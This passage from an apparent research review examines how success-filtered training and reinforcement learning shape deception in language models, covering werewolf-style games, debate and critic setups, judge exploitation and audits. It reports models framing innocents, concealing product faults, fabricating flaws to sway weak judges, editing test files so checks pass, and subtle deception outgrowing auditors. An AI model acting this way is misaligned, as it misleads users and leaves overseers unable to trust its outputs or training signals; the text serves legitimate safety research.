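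In the first stage of training, Qwen learned to imitate three stronger models. GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B each played 54 episodes of each training game. The researchers kept the 292 episodes (60%) that these models won and fine-tuned Qwen on the winners' turns. This is outcome-filtered training but not self-training, because other models played the games. Any change in Qwen's behaviour could come from the stronger models' general style of play instead of the filter, and the researchers report no control trained on lost episodes.

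The second stage was reinforcement learning on wins. Qwen held one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model filled the rest of its team, and Gemma-3-27B played the other side. For each update, the researchers dealt 36 starting positions and played each eight times. They rewarded wins, penalised losses and compared each game with the others from the same deal. The main version of the model had 180 updates, or about 52,000 games, and the researchers continued to 240 updates to see what longer training would do.

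The table shows win rates against Gemma-3-27B and some of the behaviour in those games. "Hidden side" means the werewolves and their equivalents, and "majority side" means everyone else.

| Measure | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, training games | 33% | 57% | 81% | 86% |
| Win rate, new games | 39% | 40% | 54% | 45% |
| Majority-side votes for a hidden player, training games | 41% | 63% | 82% | 91% |
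| Majority-side votes for a hidden player, new games | 38% | 47% | 64% | 65% |
| Hidden-side speeches stating a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Hidden-side speeches framing a known innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Hidden-side speeches with a white lie | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

The improvement on the training games was very reliable. A second run reached 81% after 180 updates, and ten runs with a lighter version of the method averaged 75% after 240. The improvement was less reliable on new games, where the second run had fallen back to 38% by 180 updates.

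### From false claims to accusations

The hidden side told fewer outright lies after each stage of training but accused more players it knew to be innocent. He et al. conclude that reinforcement learning changed the way the hidden side deceived others more than the amount it deceived them. The hidden side came to prefer accusations that nobody could refute from the game record.

For example, a werewolf might claim to have used a special power to inspect another player. The villager who has that power can contradict the claim, which may expose the werewolf. But when a spy in Resistance said that "Robert's consistent push for himself is very suspicious", no vote or mission result could prove that the spy didn't suspect Robert. The accusation was still deceptive, because the spy knew that Robert was innocent and wanted the others to believe otherwise.

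We would expect selection to produce this if refutable lies tend to lose games and accusations tend to win them. But the researchers don't report how often episodes with each kind of deception succeeded, so the success ratios are a guess.

The model may also have carried a habit over from its other role. On the majority side, it learned to call for votes against named players. These calls appeared in 8% of speeches after imitation and 32% after 180 updates. A werewolf with the same habit will frame innocent people almost automatically, since everyone outside its team is innocent. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because calls for a vote fell to 14% by 240 updates while framing continued to rise.

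The conclusion that the amount of deception stayed about the same is less certain than the change in its form. The three kinds of deception in the table add up to 44, 45, 48 and 50 per 100 speeches, which looks fairly stable. But one speech can contain more than one kind, and the table has no separate row for false claims about one's own role.

The rate of known falsehoods also leaves out Undercover. After 180 updates, the hidden players in that game described the other team's word as if it were their own in half of their speeches. The researchers don't give this figure for the untrained model, so the rate across all the games could have fallen by less than the table suggests, or even risen.

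The labels seem fairly trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 assigned them knowing every player's role and private information, but not which version of the model was playing or who had won. It had to support each label with an exact quotation. The researchers read 40 labels at random and agreed with all 16 that concerned framing or white lies. That check gives little information about how many instances Claude missed.

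### Behaviour outside the games

He and colleagues also tested whether the change carried over to ordinary assistant work, using a test from *AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). A model has a goal that conflicts with telling the truth, such as selling a product with a known fault, and a simulated person asks it questions. A judge then classifies the whole conversation as "truthful" if the model revealed everything relevant, a "partial lie" if it concealed the problem or gave vague and indirect answers, or "falsification" if it asserted something it knew to be untrue.

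| Conversations | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 16% | 26% | 21% | 24% |
| Partial lie | 22% | 27% | 39% | 45% |
| Falsification | 62% | 47% | 40% | 31% |

Imitation made the model more truthful. In one conversation, the imitation-trained model mentioned a known fault in a zipper, while the untrained model said there were no known issues. Reinforcement learning then reduced falsification further, but partial lies replaced it, and the share of truthful conversations did not change significantly.

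The games seem to have taught the model to avoid direct lies but not to tell the truth. This may be slightly better for a customer, since a vague answer might still make them suspicious. But if the customer never learns about the fault, they are no better off than if the seller had lied.

The figures for 240 updates should be treated with some caution because the model had deteriorated in other ways by then. When caught as the hidden player in Chameleon, it guessed the secret word only 37% of the time, compared with 92% after 180 updates. Both reinforcement-learning versions also took no action on about 4% of their turns in the conversations, compared with 0.1% after imitation, and a judge might easily read silence as concealment. Still, most of the shift towards partial lies had already happened by 180 updates.

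### New opponents

Gemma-3-27B was the only opponent in reinforcement learning, so the researchers also tested the model against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played during training. The majority side's gains carried over almost completely. Its win rate across all six games rose from 44% to 61% against Gemma, and from 41% to 57% against the new opponent. The hidden side's win rate rose from 52% to 74% against Gemma, but stayed at 37.5% against the new opponent.

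He and colleagues suggest that the model learned deception suited to its training opponent. This is plausible because a lie has to fit what its listener will believe, and the negotiators that Lewis and colleagues trained also did worse against people than against their simulated partner. Deception that works on only one listener would do less harm elsewhere, but a company that trained on conversations with its real customers would be selecting for tactics that work on those customers.

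The majority side may have had an easier task. In these tests the trained model controlled the whole team, so its members could learn to coordinate regardless of who the werewolves were. In one game of Werewolf, the villager with the power to inspect players accused two players of targeting a villager named Shirley. The other villagers, including Shirley, repeated the accusation word for word, with Shirley referring to herself by name. They then all voted out a werewolf.

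This coordination was very effective. After 180 updates, the villagers all voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, and they won 36 of those. But trusting a teammate who is a copy of yourself is different from detecting a lie. The tests didn't measure how well these villagers would do on a team of strangers, or against a werewolf who made the first convincing accusation and let everyone else repeat it.

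### When winning teaches very little

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, had much less success rewarding only wins. They also trained a model in one seat, with fixed models in the others, and gave it a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The results across six games were noisy and mostly disappointing. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, a relative of Resistance, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. In One Night Werewolf, it ended close to where it started.

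The researchers argue that a win or loss has too many causes to show how well a player argued. A player can make an excellent argument and lose because a teammate votes badly, or write nonsense and win because the other side makes a mistake.

Differences in training probably explain some of the contrast with He and colleagues' results. Their model was first trained to imitate winning games, so it began reinforcement learning with some ability to play, and each update used 288 games. Zhang and colleagues seem to have started from off-the-shelf models. Rewarding wins can therefore be enough to teach a model these games, but it doesn't work reliably.

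The Assassin in Avalon was an exception. This role is on the hidden side and can win at the end of the game by identifying Merlin, an opponent with secret knowledge of the teams. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model only as the Assassin, its results improved clearly, while models trained in three other roles made much noisier progress. The Assassin's messages also became much shorter. It often just agreed with the others during the discussions and concentrated on the final guess. Here, a model trained to win on the deceiving side learned to read the other players and say very little, and it did not need elaborate lies.

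Rewarding misdirection directly had a more predictable effect. The researchers trained models playing the werewolf's accomplice in One Night Werewolf to move other players' votes away from the werewolf and towards an innocent player of the model's choice. All five models tested directed votes to their chosen player more often after training, with improvements ranging from 2.1% to 28.7%. Qwen adopted the same tactic in the experiment by He and colleagues, where the reward was not defined in terms of votes or accusations.

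Honest teams can learn to fabricate things too. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia, Liu and Sadigh (2025) trained models on a text version of Among Us, in which "crewmates" try to identify an "imposter" who is killing them. Crewmates rewarded only for winning did better than the untrained model. They won about twice as often as that when the researchers also trained them to identify the imposter and rewarded messages that made other crewmates suspect the right player.

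The second reward depended on whether a message pointed the others towards the truth, so a false message could earn it. Crewmates sometimes made up evidence to get the real imposter voted out. Imposters learned to imitate how crewmates spoke and to accuse someone else. A success filter could also favour fabricated evidence, even on a team whose goal is to find the truth.

Some developers judge individual moves instead of whole games. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) thought it too simplistic to label all of a Werewolf player's actions by whether its side won. They applied preference optimisation to separate steps, and marked a speech as bad if the other players then voted the speaker out. They also had a model such as GPT-4o check speeches for consistency with the facts of the game.

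The resulting model won 61% of its games on average against a range of other models. But a werewolf's speech counts as good by these standards if it avoids suspicion and doesn't contradict the record, so the two checks together could favour deception that nobody can refute.

### What a count of false statements misses

In the games that He and colleagues studied, the share of speeches containing known falsehoods fell from 20% to 8% during training, while the share that framed an innocent player doubled. Counting only the falsehoods would suggest that deception had fallen by more than half. The misleading messages in *Used Car Salesbots?* pose a similar problem, because few of them needed to be outright lies.

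In some settings, such a count would miss nearly all of the deception. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us using Llama 3.2 models without further training. Gemini classified 91.2% of the deceptive messages as equivocation, meaning vague or evasive language, and only 2.2% as false statements. No type of deception predicted which side would win, so a success filter would have been unlikely to favour one type over another. However, Llama 3.2 is a fairly weak model, and some of its messages may have been vague without being deceptive.

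*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that false statements mattered more in a three-dimensional version of the game built in Minecraft. Some of the models that won most often as imposters relied heavily on such statements, while others relied on behaving like ordinary crewmates. Part of the difference may come from definitions, because Ahn and colleagues count an accusation against an innocent player as falsification, while He and colleagues put it in a separate category. The trend He and colleagues found could therefore look like a fall in lying under one scheme and a rise under the other.

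Much of the deception in the Minecraft games involved no words. Imposters pretended to carry out tasks, followed a victim until nobody else was watching, or ran from a body before anyone arrived. These acts, which an auditor reading only the players' messages would have missed, were more closely associated with winning than verbal deception was.

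## When a judge decides who won the argument

A judge has to decide which side is right, whereas the audiences for sales pitches and speeches could pick whichever message they liked. Lying would never win if the judge always knew the answer, but most judges in these experiments are weaker or know less than the models they assess, so a model could win by misleading them.

### Debate and consultancy

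*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two copies of a model to argue against each other. Both copies see a question and each states an answer, though the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. One copy's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose one debater gives a false count of the primes up to a million. It must also say how many are in each half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and the opponent points out which. They repeat this on that half, and after about 20 steps they are arguing about a single number. A judge who could not have counted the primes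 can then catch the lie by checking whether that number is prime.

If the claim holds, the success ratio of lying is below one, and a success filter will make lying rarer. This requires opponents to expose lies often enough. Suppose an honest debater wins half its debates, while a liar wins 90% of the time if the opponent misses the lie and always loses if the opponent exposes it. The liar wins more often than the honest debater whenever opponents expose fewer than 44% of lies.

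In the original proposal, judges were instructed to vote against any debater caught in a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) relaxed that rule. A debater caught lying can then still win if its other arguments are good enough, so opponents have to expose more lies to make lying a losing strategy.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on feedback, where a rater sees only the model's case for its answer. In most experiments they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and in debates they assign one side the right answer and the other the wrong one.

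When sides are assigned, training can change how well the model argues for a falsehood but not how often it does so. The verdicts can still be used to infer what a filter would do to a model that chose its own side. If two copies debate and the judge is right with probability $p$, the wrong side wins with probability $1-p$, so the success ratio of arguing for the wrong answer is $(1-p)/p$. If the judge accepts a consultant's answer with overall probability $w$, it accepts right answers with probability $w + p - \tfrac12$ and wrong answers with probability $w - p + \tfrac12$.

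The closest thing to lying that most of these experiments measure is arguing for a wrong answer. This isn't always lying, since a debater might believe the answer or can quote real evidence selectively.

### More persuasive debaters and consultants

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on QuALITY, a set of difficult reading questions. The debaters could read the story each question was about, but the judge couldn't. They could also quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

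The researchers made the debaters more persuasive without training them. In the strongest version, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade the judge. These are the judges' accuracies with that version:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

As debaters became more persuasive, the side with the right answer gained more than the side with the wrong one, and judges became more accurate. Selecting consultants for persuasiveness helped those with wrong answers more, and judges became less accurate.

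Consultants also convinced the model judge very easily. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Given its 54% accuracy, this suggests that it accepted roughly 94% of their right answers and 86% of their wrong ones. A filter that kept successful consultations would therefore have kept most of the misleading ones.

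Arnesen and colleagues later trained debaters and consultants, again on QuALITY. They first trained Llama-3-8B to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, then trained it further with a modified form of DPO, a preference optimisation method. At each turn the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the judge scored how the debate ended after each. The model learned to prefer the better-scoring speech in proportion to the difference in scores. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts, because the original agreed with even untrained consultants 72% of the time.

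Training made both the debater and the consultant more successful. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The share of consultations in which the judge accepted the consultant's answer rose from 36% to about 50%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points for debates but did not clearly change for consultancy. Averaged over the stages of training, accuracy was 77% for debates and 68% for consultancy.

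A flat accuracy makes consultancy training look more harmless than it was. If accuracy stayed at 68% throughout, the judge's acceptance of right answers rose from 54% to 68% while its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 18% to 32%. The success ratio of arguing for the wrong answer then went from 0.33 to 0.47. In debate, a rise in accuracy from about 75% to 79% would have lowered the ratio from 0.33 to 0.27. (These ratios are inferences from the published averages.)

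Training also changed how much the models quoted from the story. The debater quoted 96% more words than it had before this stage of training, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely statistically significant. Of the material the consultant quoted in its second speech, 98% had already appeared in its first. When a different model, GPT-4o, judged the same speeches, it ranked the debaters almost exactly as the training judge had (a correlation of 0.98) but agreed much less about the consultants (0.51), so the consultant had evidently learned things that worked on the training judge in particular.

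Refutation, the reason for expecting debate to work, seems to have contributed very little. The judge was almost as accurate (75%) when it read side-by-side speeches from two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. Single-round debates, which left no chance to reply, also led to verdicts as accurate as those from two-round debates. The judge mainly benefited from seeing the evidence for both answers, and these debaters rarely faced a competent attempt to expose a lie.

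### Training a solver and a critic

In both of those experiments, the judge couldn't see the story, so debate could help simply by supplying quotations. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, where the judge sees everything but isn't good enough to assess it reliably. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge supplies the reward.

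A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained to play two roles. A solver answers a competition-style mathematics problem, and a critic argues that the solution is wrong. Each can reason privately before responding. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as the judge. It reads both responses and votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. The solver's reward $r$ is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is $1-r$. If the solver gets six votes, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

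For comparison, the researchers trained one solver with the same judge but no critic, and another using the true answers. In the first two versions, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = (a-b)\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{q\,(1-q)}}.$$

Here the judge accepts a share $a$ of the correct solutions and a share $b$ of the incorrect ones. Of all solutions, a share $c$ is correct and the judge accepts a share $q$. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A useless judge can still have high accuracy. If three quarters of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts nearly everything is right about 75% of the time, but its coefficient is close to zero.

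Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge became steadily less reliable. The solver had learned to sway the judge without improving the mathematics. One technique for doing this appeared in almost every solution by 60% of the way through training. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

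With a critic, the judge's reliability stayed stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. The peaks themselves were fairly close:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. Its effect after accuracy peaks probably matters more in practice, because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

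Some of the stability may have come from slower training. For debate, Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so by any given step the solver had had less chance to learn to exploit the judge. But preliminary debates with a critic that didn't learn did no better than having no critic, which suggests that a critic that could adapt made some difference.

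They also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred, much as El and Zou had selected messages. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster. The comparisons conveyed the judge's preferences efficiently, but those preferences depended partly on things other than correctness.

Models may also generalise better at swaying the judge than at mathematics. Models rewarded by the judge received almost as much reward on new problems as on training problems, whereas the model trained on true answers showed a much larger gap. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar for every question, while mathematical skills are specific to certain problems. If so, a model trained with a success filter could learn a widely applicable form of manipulation from relatively few kept episodes.

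### What the critic learns

If the critic accepts a correct solution, the judge will probably agree and the critic will get almost no reward. Inventing or exaggerating a flaw gives it at least some chance of a reward. The success ratio of false criticism is therefore likely to be above one whenever the solver is right, even if exposing real errors is easier than inventing them.

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and told that misleading the judge would be a failure of its role. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved the same way as a critic instructed simply to make the strongest case against the solution. Much of its later criticism was legitimate, such as pointing out steps the solver had skipped, but it also learned to raise trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems.

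In early experiments, which had no word limit, the critic's messages grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. The judge was biased towards longer arguments, and the critic had learned to exploit this. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalising any excess. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

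Khan and colleagues had also limited the length of arguments because of the same bias. A word limit counters this bias but doesn't make the arguments any more truthful, and a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

The judge's ability affected the two roles differently. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the critic relied mostly on bluffing and often invented flaws. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and restored the solver's accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge. But the solver's replies also became more aggressive, so verdicts can improve without either side behaving better.

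In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver's accuracy rose to about its usual peak, presumably because correct solutions were still the easiest way to win. When they instructed the critic to mislead the weakened judge, training with the same reward did not correct it, and the critic kept fabricating errors that the judge believed.

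Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on easier mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training. The model could solve most of the problems at the start, so the researchers limited how much it could reason.

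The odds formula shows how a solver can improve while its judge becomes less reliable. Suppose an honest critic leaves the judge accepting 90% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones, a ratio of 3. A dishonest critic might reduce those rates to 20% and 5%, a ratio of 4. The judge would now reject most correct solutions, yet a success filter would favour correct solutions more strongly than before. A developer who looked only at the solver's accuracy could easily miss that the same model was learning to deceive in its role as critic.

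### Does the critic need to be trained?

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training with selection, which takes less compute. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was right after reading each criticism. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the critic sent the most damaging of, say, ten criticisms and the solver sent the solution that best survived such criticism.

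Without a critic, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy on ten programming questions, even as the judge accepted more of them. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy, but choosing the critic's most damaging criticisms made no clear difference compared with using its ordinary ones. An optional reply from the solver improved accuracy on the programming questions and on visual puzzles, but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs.

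These results conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that the critic had to learn alongside the solver, possibly because the selection was mild. Taking the best of 20 attempts can make any solution at most 20 times more likely, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually find tricks that get past a fixed critic and that no sample of 50 would contain. The Arcadia Alignment researchers acknowledge that their method can't show whether a solver that learns a trick on one question would use it on others. They tested only 28 questions in their main experiments. They suggest that a better critic may help only once a solver has learned to beat the ordinary one.

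An untrained critic doesn't always help either. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of debater and judge on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, the critic made the judge clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The improvement came mostly from a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points in how often the judge endorsed wrong answers, which matters because training on those endorsements would teach a solver to mislead.

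In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers. The judge also checked claims much less often once it had a critic's opinion, and tended to summarise that opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it knows more than the judge and the judge verifies its claims, though five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

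Their format also avoids one of the incentives for dishonesty. The critic can agree with the solver and both can win, so the critic loses nothing by saying that a correct solution is correct. The researchers didn't train either side, however, so it is unclear whether a critic would stay honest if its reward depended on the verdict.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

The experiments so far treat a debater as lying if it defends a wrong answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared arguments that models believed with arguments they didn't. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and contentious issues, repeated and reworded the questions, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then debated, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

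All four models were more persuasive when they defended the view they had given earlier. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without seeing the debates, it rated the ones that went against a model's view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues speculate that arguing against one's beliefs may lead to more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people.

The persuasive advantage may have come more from the judge's opinions than from sincerity. In debates where both sides wrote simultaneously, the judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was defending it. Language models often share views on moral questions. If Haiku already agreed with the debaters' usual positions, those positions would win more often even if the debaters argued them no better.

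When the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with the models' own views, the models often chose to defend the judge's side. They rarely did so without a description of the judge. A success filter would reward switching sides if it helped the model win, so even if sincere arguments have an advantage, the filter may not make a model sincere when it can choose its position.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models respond to debate. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, and another defended a false one. The researchers recruited people so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic.

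Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The group that read debates started lower and had more room to improve, so comparing the two groups somewhat exaggerates the benefit of debate.

Results for model judges were mixed. When the researchers gave the models no artificial beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although this could have been chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

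The formula $(1-p)/p$ turns these results into success ratios for arguing the wrong side:

| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy after debate | Success ratio of the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Human | 88% | 0.14 |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | 76% | 0.32 |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | 77% | 0.30 |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Human | 57.6% | 0.74 |
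| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 90.4% | 0.11 |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.9% | 0.27 |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Gemma-3-4B | 47.5% | 1.1 |

In most of these cases a success filter would favour the truth, often strongly. It would favour the truth only weakly with the misinformed human judges, and would slightly favour falsehood with Gemma. The stronger models' high accuracy also depends heavily on what they already knew, so it may not carry over to questions they can't answer alone.

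Adding more judges is one possible remedy. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of identical models did not improve significantly. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

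### When a judge rates a whole conversation

A model judge can also rate ordinary conversations in which nobody is trying to establish the truth. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on role-played social situations, such as negotiating a price or persuading a friend to join a trip. GPT-4 scored each character from 0 to 10 on how well it had achieved its private goal, and the researchers used the high-scoring conversations as training data.

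Mistral was trained in two ways. In self-reinforcement, it played both characters and trained on its own successes, which is outcome-filtered self-training. In behaviour cloning, it imitated highly rated conversations between copies of GPT-4. The best model came from behaviour cloning followed by self-reinforcement.

On 14 difficult situations, GPT-4 gave the best trained model an average score of 5.71, almost the same as the 5.89 it gave itself in the same roles. Human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25. GPT-4 therefore overrated the trained model by 1.42 points and itself by 0.64. The gap between GPT-4's ratings and the human ratings widened as training raised the scores. Human raters still thought the trained model was better than the original, so some of the improvement was real.

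The widening gap shows that the filter selected partly for qualities that GPT-4 rated highly and people didn't. Wang and colleagues don't identify those qualities or measure deception, so the extra points could have come from a style that GPT-4 rated highly as easily as from manipulation of the other character.

The researchers report that their method made the model safer, but the evidence comes from one situation, which they tested nine times for each model in each role. One character wants to injure someone, and the other tries to prevent it. These are the results for the first character:

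| Model | Expressed intention to injure | Average number of toxic words |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral-7B | 100% | 3.6 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 100% | 5.5 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 100% | 7.5 |
| Both | 44% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 0.3 |

Only the combined method made the model safer. Self-reinforcement alone, the version closest to a pure success filter, left the injury rate unchanged and raised the number of toxic words. However, the original model took a meaningful part in only 22% of these conversations (two out of nine), so some of the increase in toxic words may have occurred because the model had learned to keep talking.

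A more capable judge may not close the gap. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that models trained against judges that reason before scoring did well even according to a separate, stronger judge. They did so by learning to produce adversarial outputs, which get high scores by exploiting how judges work. These outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark with a model judge. Checking with a second model would have been much less useful here than for the consultants that Arnesen and colleagues trained, whose tricks transferred poorly to another judge and so would have been exposed.

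## Filters that look at more than the outcome

A developer who suspects that deception helps episodes succeed can add a check on how they succeeded to the success filter, and keep only the successful episodes that pass it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude from their bargaining experiments that negotiators trained on profit will need honesty constraints, or something similar, before deployment. The odds formula shows how good the added check has to be.

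### The arithmetic of an audit

Suppose an audit removes a fraction $c$ of the successful episodes that use a manipulative tactic, and wrongly removes a fraction $f$ of the other successes. Each round then multiplies the tactic's odds by

$$\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{1-c}{1-f},$$

where $a/b$ is the success ratio as before. The tactic stops spreading once this number falls to one. With a success ratio of 1.2 and no false alarms, the audit only has to catch one manipulative success in six. With a ratio of 3, it has to catch two in three. False alarms raise the requirement slightly (at a ratio of 1.2, wrongly removing 5% of honest successes raises it from 17% to 21%), and an audit that flags episodes at random has no effect on the odds.

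These are encouraging numbers, since even a mediocre auditor can catch one lie in six. But the formula assumes that the auditor catches every version of the tactic equally often. Suppose a model deceives in 2% of episodes with a success ratio of 1.2. Four fifths of the deception consists of crude lies, which the auditor catches 90% of the time, and the rest is subtle and gets caught 5% of the time. The auditor catches 73% of the deception at the start, far more than it seems to need. This is what happens over 20 rounds, if there are no false alarms:

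| Rounds | Crude lies | Subtle deception | All deception | Episodes the auditor would flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.46% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.07% |
| 20 | 0% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0.27% |

Subtle deception still grows by 14% a round, because $1.2 \times 0.95 = 1.14$. After 20 rounds the model deceives more than twice as often as it did at the start, while the auditor flags less than a fifth as many episodes. A developer who relied on the auditor's count would wrongly conclude that the filter had reduced deception.

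### Two tests with a single agent

Two experiments have tested filters of this kind on models that cheat at a task. Both use a single agent, so the cheating exploits a scoring program and doesn't mislead other agents.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues gave models an arithmetic puzzle as two files, one for the solution and one with the test that checks it. A model could solve the puzzle or edit the files so that the test passed anyway. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 attempts, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of those involved cheating, which an ordinary success filter can't detect because it checks only whether the test passed.

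The researchers fine-tuned other models on the kept attempts, then trained them further with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated after fine-tuning, but it cheated in 96% of its attempts by the end of reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed every cheating example before fine-tuning and repeated the rest of the training, cheating stayed near zero. The model also solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried. Telling the model not to tamper with the tests also suppressed cheating, but the stricter wording of that instruction reduced honest success to zero.

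This result depends on a perfect audit, which was possible because a program can check arithmetic exactly. It also depends on the model not finding the trick by itself. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, without any fine-tuning, and two of them learned to cheat. Cleaner examples could not have prevented that. The cleaning took little work because it happened once, on a fixed set of attempts by another model. In self-training, the model writes new episodes every round, and the developer would have to audit each batch.

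Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, tested an imperfect audit on rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They hid the correct answer to each mathematics problem in its ID number. A model that copied the answer could still write plausible reasoning, so reading the reasoning was a poor way to detect the copying.

The method instead looks at how training on each solution would change the model. It computes the gradient for each solution and compresses it into a short "fingerprint". A clustering program then sorts the fingerprints into two groups, and an inspector (a strong language model in these experiments) reads 16 solutions from each to decide which group contains the cheating solutions.

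The researchers took a model that had partly learned to cheat, sampled new solutions, kept those with correct answers, and then used fingerprints to discard likely cheats. These are the shares of test problems that the model solved without relying on the leaked answer:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuned on random successes | 32.0% | 15.9% |
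| Fine-tuned on successes that passed the fingerprint filter | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Trained without leaked answers | 48.4% | 36.5% |

The filter recovered a little over a third of the gap in mathematics and less than a quarter in programming. In mathematics, about 12% of the solutions it kept still failed the researchers' own test for cheating.

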